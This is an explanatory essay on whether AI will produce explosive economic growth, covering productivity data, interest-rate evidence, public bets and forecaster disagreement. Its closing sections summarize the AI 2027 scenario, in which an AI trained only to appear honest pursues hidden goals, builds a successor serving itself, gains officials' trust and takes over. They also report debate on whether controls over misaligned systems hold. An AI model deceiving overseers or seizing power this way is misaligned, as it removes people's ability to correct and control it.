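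Weak productivity figures therefore don't prove that AI has had little effect, but there is a limit to how much they could miss. Free advice and better software could plausibly provide unrecorded benefits worth half a percent of US GDP, which is about $155 billion, or roughly $450 a person. Ten percent would be about $3.1 trillion, or $9,000 a person, with a further gain of at least that size every year. Errors in GDP could obscure the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and the OECD's, but explosive growth would soon show up in the figures.

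## What interest rates and bets imply

GDP figures can show explosive growth only after it begins, but interest rates might show sooner whether investors expect it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* in January 2023, and concluded that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting AI that would transform the economy within 30 years. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

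### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be dead by then. Those who expect to be richer may also prefer to borrow and spend some of that money now. In both cases there is less money to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

Economists express this choice with the Euler equation:

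u′(C₀) = p × β × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here u′(C) is the value of one more dollar to a person who already consumes C. The left side is what someone gives up by saving a dollar today. The right side is the expected benefit next year, when the dollar has grown to 1 + r at interest rate r. The person lives to spend it with probability p, and β, slightly below one, accounts for impatience. An extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so higher expected consumption next year makes saving less attractive, and r must rise until the two sides are equal again.

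If growth is certain, the equation simplifies to

r = ρ + η × g

where g is growth in consumption per person, ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of death, and η is again the desire for steady consumption. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and η at 1, which gives:

- with growth of 2%, r = 1% + 2% = 3%
- with growth of 30%, r = 1% + 30% = 31%

Korinek and Suh's formula for growth after full automation is the same equation rearranged. They use higher values for ρ and η, so their 18% growth comes with a real return of 40%.

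Rates would rise much less if investors thought explosive growth was merely possible. After years of 30% growth, bondholders would be so rich that repayment would mean almost nothing to them, much as if the borrower had defaulted. Lenders should therefore demand extra interest roughly equal to the yearly chance of such growth. If that chance is 1%, a long-term bond should pay about one extra percentage point.

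Chow and colleagues calculated how several AI forecasts would affect interest rates. In their model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing human extinction and otherwise raises economic growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

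A half-point rise in real interest rates would be hard to notice, since the 30-year real rate rose two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and central bank policy. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against confident forecasts of explosive growth in the near future, but they are little help in judging a forecast that gives it a 10% chance.

### What long-term rates have done

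Chow and colleagues tested the theory on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following ten years. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates were also higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The bond data cover only a few decades in countries whose economies move together, and nobody in either dataset was expecting growth close to 30%.

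At the end of 2022, the US 10-year and 30-year real rates were both 1.6%. Based on the historical pattern, the 10-year rate implied GDP growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. In March 2026, Basil Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

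Rates have risen since then. The 30-year real rate averaged 2.66% in April, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that it was around 3% by mid-August, close to an 18-year high. The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Both rates are 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI had caused the whole increase, the increase would correspond in the table to somewhere between a 20% and a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

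Much of the increase probably has other causes. The US government is borrowing about 6% of GDP this year, central banks have stopped buying bonds, and investors expect them to raise short-term rates. AI companies are borrowing heavily too. By August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. Lenders want higher returns for holding so many bonds, even if they expect the economy to grow at its usual pace.

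Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They consider inflation and government deficits more important, though *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February has been in real rates. The 30-year yield, before subtracting inflation, rose by about one point between late February and early October, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). By ING's estimate, AI would account for about 0.2 points of that. In the simple formula, rates would rise by about that much if investors expected growth of 2.2% instead of 2%, or if they kept expecting 2% but saw an extra 0.2% chance each year of explosive growth. The rise in yields is therefore consistent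 with either a modest forecast like the economists' or a small chance that the AI insiders are right.

The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI has had even that much influence. When AI shares fell sharply in early November on fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks takes this as evidence that government debt is pushing up yields. But one week is a short test, and share prices can fall without anyone changing their view of growth in the 2040s.

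### Whether AI could lower interest rates

Bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

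In a standard model, such a fall means that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, which would be an odd response to faster AI progress. The cumulative effect is also uncertain. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, but the 30-year real rate rose by about one point over the period. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose after companies released models that anyone can download and modify, so the total effect of AI releases may be smaller.

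Another explanation is that AI may enrich shareholders while making other people's incomes less secure, which would raise demand for safe bonds. In a model of this by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave the opposite result. It assumed that richer households would control more of the AI workforce when it arrived, which pushed interest rates up beforehand.

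Chow and colleagues anticipated the concern about inequality. They argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so rates would rise if those investors expected to become much richer, even if most people did not. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Their reply is less convincing for 11% growth, which is within the range Amodei has suggested. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against his forecast than against 30% growth.

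Rates might also fail to rise if AI creates new things that people badly want. If it led to an expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life, even very rich people would have a reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that the link between growth and interest rates could break if AI creates new goods, or if people care only about having more than their neighbours. Neither exception applies to extinction, which would still discourage saving.

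### Whether traders would correct a mistake

Investors may be wrong about AI. Chow and colleagues argue, however, that markets are often better informed than they look. For example, after the US tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bomb contained lithium. The comparison with AI is imperfect because some people knew what was in the bomb, but nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in 2035.

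Anyone who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. Traders who foresaw such a rise could make large profits, and their trades would push rates towards the right level.

Traders who bet that AI will raise interest rates might have to wait years for other investors to agree, and could run out of money first if rates fell in the meantime. Those who expect sudden extinction would never collect their winnings, and those who expect extraordinary wealth would receive most of theirs when they needed money least. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote, so a small group of AI insiders could be right without moving the price much. Rates are therefore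 better evidence of what large investors believe than of what will happen.

### What AI share prices add

High share prices are an even less reliable guide to expected growth. For a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate,

share price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends in the whole market grow with the economy and η is 1, r − g always equals ρ, or 1%, so share prices relative to dividends are the same at 30% growth as at 2%. If η is 2, r − g rises from 3% to 31%, and share prices fall about 90% relative to dividends. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors who expect explosive growth could push share prices up or down.

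AI companies' shares can be expensive even if investors don't expect explosive growth. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to US growth for ten years. The economy would then produce about 5% more, or an extra $1.5 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a fifth of that as profit and investors paid 20 times profits for the shares, their shares would be worth $6 trillion more.

Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. If AI took over their jobs or made their other investments worthless, the shares might rise and make up for some of the loss. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, shows in a model that this motive can make AI shares expensive, so a high price could reflect fear of AI as much as confidence in it.

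Spending by AI companies is more direct evidence of what their managers expect. Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, estimate that investment by large technology companies, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, but with great uncertainty. The companies doing the spending are also the most optimistic about AI, so their plans partly reflect the same views as the insiders' forecasts.

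### The August 2026 bet

Some people on each side have bet directly on growth. Ben Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll proposed a bet in a post on X in mid-August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie were among those who took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three separate bets.

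| Bets on explosive growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. If statisticians include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide GDP by the number of humans. They adjust the stakes for consumer price inflation and settle as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in official data. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' honour and reputation.

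The side betting on explosive growth gains $4 for every $1 it risks. If p is the chance of winning, it breaks even when

p × 4 = 1 − p

which gives p = 20%. If the bettors care only about the expected number of dollars, MacAskill's side must think the chance is above 20%, and Moll's side must think it is lower. The odds don't reveal how far above or below. Someone who gave explosive growth a 25% chance would take the bet, and so would someone who was certain of it.

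Dollars may also be worth less in a booming economy, which inflation adjustment does not correct. If v is the value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with its value otherwise, the break-even chance becomes

p = 1/(1 + 4v)

If a dollar is worth half as much to a winner who has become richer, the break-even chance rises to 33%. If it is worth a tenth as much, the figure is 71%. Moll could therefore sensibly bet against explosive growth even if he thought its chance was somewhat above 20%, because he would pay out only in a world where he could easily afford it.

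The correction may be small, because the bet settles soon after growth takes off. If Americans were only 15% richer by then and the value of a dollar fell in proportion, the break-even chance would be 22%, or higher if the winners could already see much greater wealth coming. MacAskill also has reason to value the money because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

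A break-even chance of 20% is high compared with what bond prices seem to imply. If investors saw a 20% chance of growth jumping from 2% to 30% at the end of 2031, Chow and colleagues' values for ρ and η imply that today's 10-year real rate would be about 1.5 percentage points higher. The rate has risen by only 1.3 points since the end of 2022, and most of that rise is probably unrelated to expected growth from AI. Either most investors put the chance well below 20%, or they respond to AI in a way the simple model misses.

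Moll's side can also win the bet if growth far exceeds the economists' forecasts. For example, MacAskill would lose if growth in income per person reached 12% in 2030 and stayed there, or if it first passed 15% in 2034.

### Barnett's earlier bets

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, made two similar bets in 2023. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if yearly world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak by January 1, 2043. Ted Sanders bet $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and the economist Bryan Caplan bet $2,000 against $500. In the bet with Sanders, Barnett also wins if world energy use passes the same threshold. Caplan expects shortages, slow distribution and above all politics to hold growth back, and points to building permits that take a decade.

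The odds are again four to one, but each stake is a sum invested in US shares in July 2023, and the loser pays what those shares are worth when the bet ends. Caplan explained that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. If share prices rise as fast as incomes, the prize will keep its value relative to the winner's income, and the break-even probability will stay near 20%. But share prices might lag far behind incomes during explosive growth, and Barnett's winnings could then still be worth little to him.

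## Why argument has not brought the two groups together

A bet makes both sides state their odds but doesn't show either side why the other is so confident. In two projects in 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI explain their reasoning to each other for weeks or months. Neither brought the two sides much closer.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One of its dozens of questions was whether world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous peak. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for well-argued explanations. They also earned rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the other side's best arguments.

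Over four months of discussion, the median superforecaster's forecast fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's began and ended at 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The AI experts' figure went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

The institute's own data cast some doubt on this gap. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the tournament forecasts with answers to the same question in a survey the institute ran in the following months. The tournament column covers only people who also answered the later survey.

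| Group | Chance of 15% growth by 2100, tournament | Same question, later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The 25% median comes from five people. In a later survey, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. That survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have given it less thought, but a median of 23 answers is still a better guide to a profession's views than a median of five.

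Small changes in wording also mattered. The later survey asked separately for the chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", which it defined as the same 15% growth. The AI specialists' median answer was 15%, three times their figure for 2100, even though the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. People evidently struggle to estimate the probability of such a remote event, so the exact ratio between the groups' answers means little.

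The survey also asked how likely it was that, by 2070, there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance and AI specialists 20%. Superforecasters thought 15% growth by 2070 was less than a third as likely as such AI, while AI specialists thought it was three quarters as likely. As in the institute's 2026 survey, the groups seem to have differed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

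Superforecasters are generalists rather than economists, and they earned the title mostly for their forecasts on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. They are a reasonable stand-in for economists because the two groups' growth forecasts in the 2026 survey were close, but the tournament did not directly test whether economists and AI researchers can persuade each other.

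Neither side's record since then gives the other much reason to defer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, earlier than either group expected. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030.

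### Eight weeks of closer argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that participants had been too busy with other questions to absorb the arguments about AI. In response, the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 debating whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The project is therefore only indirect evidence about the dispute over growth.

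Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar specialists who were worried about AI. Asterisk says each participant committed 20 to 80 hours, but Rosenberg and colleagues report 25 to 100, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with an opponent. Each pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change someone's mind.

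The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument explained little of even this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is possible does not explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that might settle the matter, but even one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic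 effects, which people often discuss, did not look like a promising way to change minds either.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting. They wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The worried group gave theory more weight. People divide over explosive growth in much the same way, because the case for it also relies on several plausible steps leading to something nobody has observed.

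The institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which made large changes of mind less likely. Scholars who join adversarial collaborations in other fields do sometimes change their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But academic opponents can often design a study together and look at the result, whereas in 2023 no experiment could settle a disagreement about the year 2100.

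### Weak evidence and starting beliefs

Matt Clancy, who argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in 2023, writes in the Asterisk essay that people are still having the same debate with the same arguments. He thinks nobody has won because the arguments are weak. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth heads towards infinity under some assumptions and stays near its usual rate under others. Readers still have to decide which assumptions are realistic.

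Historical analogies have the same weakness, because the choice of precedent largely determines the forecast. Electricity suggests that AI will raise growth late and modestly, while the Industrial Revolution suggests that growth can accelerate permanently.

Clancy argues that people should not change their minds much when the evidence is this weak. Their views on AI and growth then depend mainly on the beliefs they started with, formed over a lifetime from evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. He admits that this explanation is partly circular if a strong argument just means one that persuades people.

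Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows how this works:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Two people might start at the tournament's medians of 5% and 25%, which are odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 3. Both see an AI system pass an impressive test and agree that this result is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming. Their odds become 2 to 19 and 2 to 3, or 9.5% and 40%. The table also shows the effect of stronger evidence.

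| Likelihood ratio | Person who starts at 5% | Person who starts at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 34% | 77% | 42 |
| 100 | 84% | 97% | 13 |

Both people reason correctly and agree about what the evidence means, yet the gap between them widens until the evidence is overwhelming. A run of moderately impressive AI results could therefore move both sides in the same direction while making them look more divided.

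A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann makes lasting disagreement harder to excuse. It shows that if rational people start with identical beliefs and everyone knows everyone else's conclusions, those conclusions must be the same, because each person learns from the fact that others disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. In Clancy's explanation, the two groups start with different beliefs.

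But different starting beliefs cannot explain all of the tournament's results. The superforecasters' fall from 5% to 2.5% means that they treated what they heard as roughly two-to-one evidence against explosive growth. If the AI experts had read it the same way, their median would have fallen from 25% to about 14%, but it did not fall at all. With so few AI experts, this could be chance, or each group may have given more credit to the arguments it already liked.

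The tournament's organisers lean towards that second possibility. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing weak evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. That is easier to do when a question will not resolve for decades and nobody will be embarrassed by a wrong answer. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be. This evidence comes from questions about catastrophe and mainly concerns the worried side.

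Events have since changed views that argument did not. The institute's June 2026 panel report, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, compares the same people's answers in the panel's first and eighth waves. In the eighth wave, 53% of experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", up from 38% in the first. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth. This kind of shift is what Clancy's account would lead us to expect, since strong evidence should move everyone in the same direction whatever they believed before. It is less clear that growth forecasts have shifted too, as they had barely moved by the February wave.

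### What economists and AI researchers look at

Economists' training gives them particular starting beliefs, which Tamay Besiroglu discussed in an October 2025 talk at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reported in *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. He cited a survey of leading growth economists, including Charles Jones, Robert Gordon and Angus Deaton, who overwhelmingly expected world growth of about 2% a year for the next century. Most were 90% confident that it would be between 1% and 4%. Even 4% growth would make the economy 50 times as large in a century, but these forecasts leave almost no probability for growth of 15%.

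Besiroglu gave three reasons for this confidence. Economists extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War. They prefer simple models they can fit to data, and treat abilities that no AI has yet shown as speculation. They also tend to study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads, more than what happens when a new kind appears. The task-based forecasts by Acemoglu and others fit this last description well.

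These habits have a good justification. Aggregate data already reflect the effects of every bottleneck, failed project and regulatory delay, even those economists don't know about, while a theory of full automation includes only the obstacles its author has thought of. Distrusting claims that this time is different would also have served an economist well for the past 150 years. The obvious flaw in this rule is that it would also lead economists to dismiss a correct claim just before a real break.

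AI researchers more often start with what a machine could do and work out what that would mean for the economy. In the talk, Besiroglu returned to the comparison between chips and brains that underlies his work with Erdil. If software were as efficient as a brain, a $50,000 data-centre chip could pay for itself within a year, and the economy could double every year. The numbers are concrete, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about software, and no growth statistic can test it in advance. The same reasoning leads to forecasts that sound absurd to most economists. One of Besiroglu's examples was the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, will exist by 2040.

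Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders overestimate growth mainly because they generalize from what they see around them. A programmer at an AI company may watch the amount of software a team can write double in a year. If the whole software industry did the same, and software is 2% of GDP, the direct gain to the economy would be about 2% of GDP.

The same objection applies to economists, whose statistics are published late and average the fastest-changing industry with all the others. Someone inside an AI company could be the first to notice a change that later spreads through the whole economy. To decide which group is right, we would need to know whether software and AI research are unusual or just changing earlier than other industries, and we can't learn that from a programmer's experience or today's GDP.

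Moll and Imas also suggest that insiders may find the mathematics of growth theory too appealing. But economists wrote most of that mathematics, and a model that keeps growth modest can be just as elegant. Some of the disagreement may come from imprecise language. Moll and Imas cite a post by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as 100% annual growth. Two doublings in a decade, however, would take annual growth of only about 15%, near the top of the range that Douglas's employer, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

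### Incentives and selection

The last possible explanation Moll and Imas give is motivated reasoning. AI companies need to raise enormous sums, and investors will pay more if they expect explosive economic growth soon. In a passage that Gans quotes, Acemoglu points to how much wealth and political influence AI leaders have gained. Such incentives can bias even honest people, and May, writing about weak arguments on AI, thinks that AI leaders probably believe their own hype.

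May adds that incentives mislead critics too, because intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens may become less careful about the arguments they accept against it. AI also threatens economists' livelihoods, since much of their work is writing, coding and analysing data. Economists have professional reasons for caution as well. If an economist forecasts 2% and is wrong, nearly all their colleagues will have been wrong too, whereas a failed forecast of 30% could be remembered for the rest of their career.

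Selection affects both groups in similar ways. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go and work on it, where they mostly talk to others who made the same choice. Students who find theories of explosive growth convincing may leave economics or never enter it. The two groups could therefore stay just as far apart even if everyone in them reasoned well.

Incentives don't predict individual views very well, though. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and would presumably benefit if investors thought full automation was close. Yet on the Dwarkesh Podcast they predicted full automation in 2045 or later and doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible, though they still expected explosive economic growth. Erdil had earlier debated Matthew Barnett when both worked at Epoch AI. They had much the same evidence, but their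 estimates of the time left until some major milestones differed by a factor of two or three. Acemoglu and Gans, both economists, also disagree publicly about AI.

### Economists who have moved towards the AI companies

Some economists have changed their minds. Tom Cunningham had studied the economics of AI for two years, partly at OpenAI, before he wrote *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft note on what would happen if machines could do everything people do, including physical work. He says that he had read the arguments for explosive growth without absorbing them, and that he usually responded to alarming predictions by finding a historical parallel and saying that this too would pass. He now thinks that such AI might arrive and that its economic effects would be unlike anything in history. He expects his friends in both fields to ask why he spends time on these ideas, the economists because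 they think the ideas are obviously wrong and the AI researchers because they think they are obviously right.

His reasoning uses a textbook model. Suppose there are 100 million AI workers in 2030, each as capable as a person, and that their number doubles every year. Before long they make up most of the workforce, so the total supply of labour also nearly doubles each year. If labour's share of income is two thirds, doubling the labour supply raises output by

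2^(2/3) − 1 = 59%

even before anyone builds more machines. (Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third, which understates his own case.)

He also tests the standard objection that technology spreads slowly. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but businesses adopt the technology so slowly that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. Growth in the first year would be hard to notice. After five years, however, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and closing even a small part of the gap each year would have more than doubled actual output. Slow adoption would therefore delay rapid growth by a few years but not prevent it, provided that potential output doubles every year. That is a very strong assumption, because the supply of robots, energy and materials for the AI workers would have to keep pace.

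Cunningham asks whether other economists accept the premise. Some have told him that their growth forecasts stay moderate under rapid AI progress because such AI could either raise or lower GDP. He replies that their forecasts for that case should then span a much wider range, with worse outcomes at the low end. But in the institute's 2026 survey, respondents' low-end forecasts were higher under rapid progress than overall. They apparently expected rapid progress to raise growth, but not by much. This supports Cunningham's suspicion that many people do not picture human-level AI literally when a questionnaire describes it. However, respondents who pictured it clearly and believed in weak links would probably give similar forecasts.

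Other economists now work with AI companies without adopting the insiders' forecasts. Charles Jones, now at Anthropic, wrote the company's three growth scenarios with Korinek and others, and they read like ordinary academic economics. As Coyle points out, the extreme scenario includes unemployment of 12%, and 18% among cognitive workers, which is unlikely to help sell the product. Working together has given the two sides a common set of equations, but they still disagree.

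These moves also make the groups harder to compare. An economist who becomes convinced of explosive growth, joins an AI company and publishes a forecast then counts as an AI insider. The remaining economists would look as sceptical as before, even if argument had persuaded many of their former colleagues. Jones's move has the opposite effect, because an insider who expects growth to rise slowly makes the AI companies look more cautious even though nobody has changed their mind.

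## Whether the split matches the divide over AI takeover

The dispute about growth resembles another dispute, over whether people will stay in control of AI. Some people think advanced AI may soon escape human control and take power. Others see AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in charge. The first group usually expects explosive growth, and the second expects gradual growth. But some people combine the views differently, and an answer to one question does not settle the other.

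### The takeover view

The best-known version of the takeover view is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain uses AI to improve its own AI. Its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help in early 2026, 10 times as fast by June 2027, and 50 times as fast by September. OpenBrain is then running 300,000 copies of its best AI system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but a shortage of computing power for experiments holds them back.

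OpenBrain tries to train the system to be honest, but in most areas it can only reward answers that look honest. The system ends up with other aims, such as succeeding at tasks and gaining influence. Staff notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. The system then designs a successor that serves its own goals, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice.

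In one ending of AI 2027, the economy booms as people lose control. GDP is "ballooning" by December 2027, which the AI Futures Project describes as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Economic growth speeds up about 30-fold over a few years. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The scenario also has an ending in which the fictional company OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

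### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They argue that AI affects the world when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the process in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step has its own speed limit, and that better AI cannot remove the limits on the later steps. They compare the obstacles to those in air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

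They therefore expect AI to raise growth gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They do not expect AI progress to stall, and think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They say they expect larger effects on jobs than many economists who study the subject do.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will share human goals. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two colleagues who wrote *AI 2027* with him. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control such systems without any scientific breakthrough. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree about weaker systems, but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

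The two teams also disagree about how much political skill AI could acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a takeover like the one in *AI 2027* is less likely, because the AI in that scenario gains power mainly by winning officials' trust. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their scenario would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, since no ordinary lobbyist has persuaded a government to hand over its armed forces and much of its industry.

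### Why the two disputes overlap

Both disputes depend on whether AI can automate AI research. If it can, and progress accelerates as a result, AI might soon be able to do most human work and might also become too capable for people to supervise. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself in this way within 2 to 10 years, and calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

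Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because AI cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. But in their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Evidence from AI companies in late 2026 is mixed on whether self-improvement has begun.

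Institutions also affect forecasts of both growth and takeover. Regulators and cautious managers slow growth when they make businesses wait to use AI, and the same caution can keep untested systems away from weapons and power grids. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China abandon this caution because they fear losing a race. They waive regulations in special economic zones and give AI a larger military role.

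Matthew Yglesias offers a simpler reason for the overlap. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he argues that most people who dismiss warnings about AI doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, rather than being optimistic about it. Someone with that doubt has little reason to expect either a takeover or 30% growth.

### What the two teams would agree on if AGI arrived

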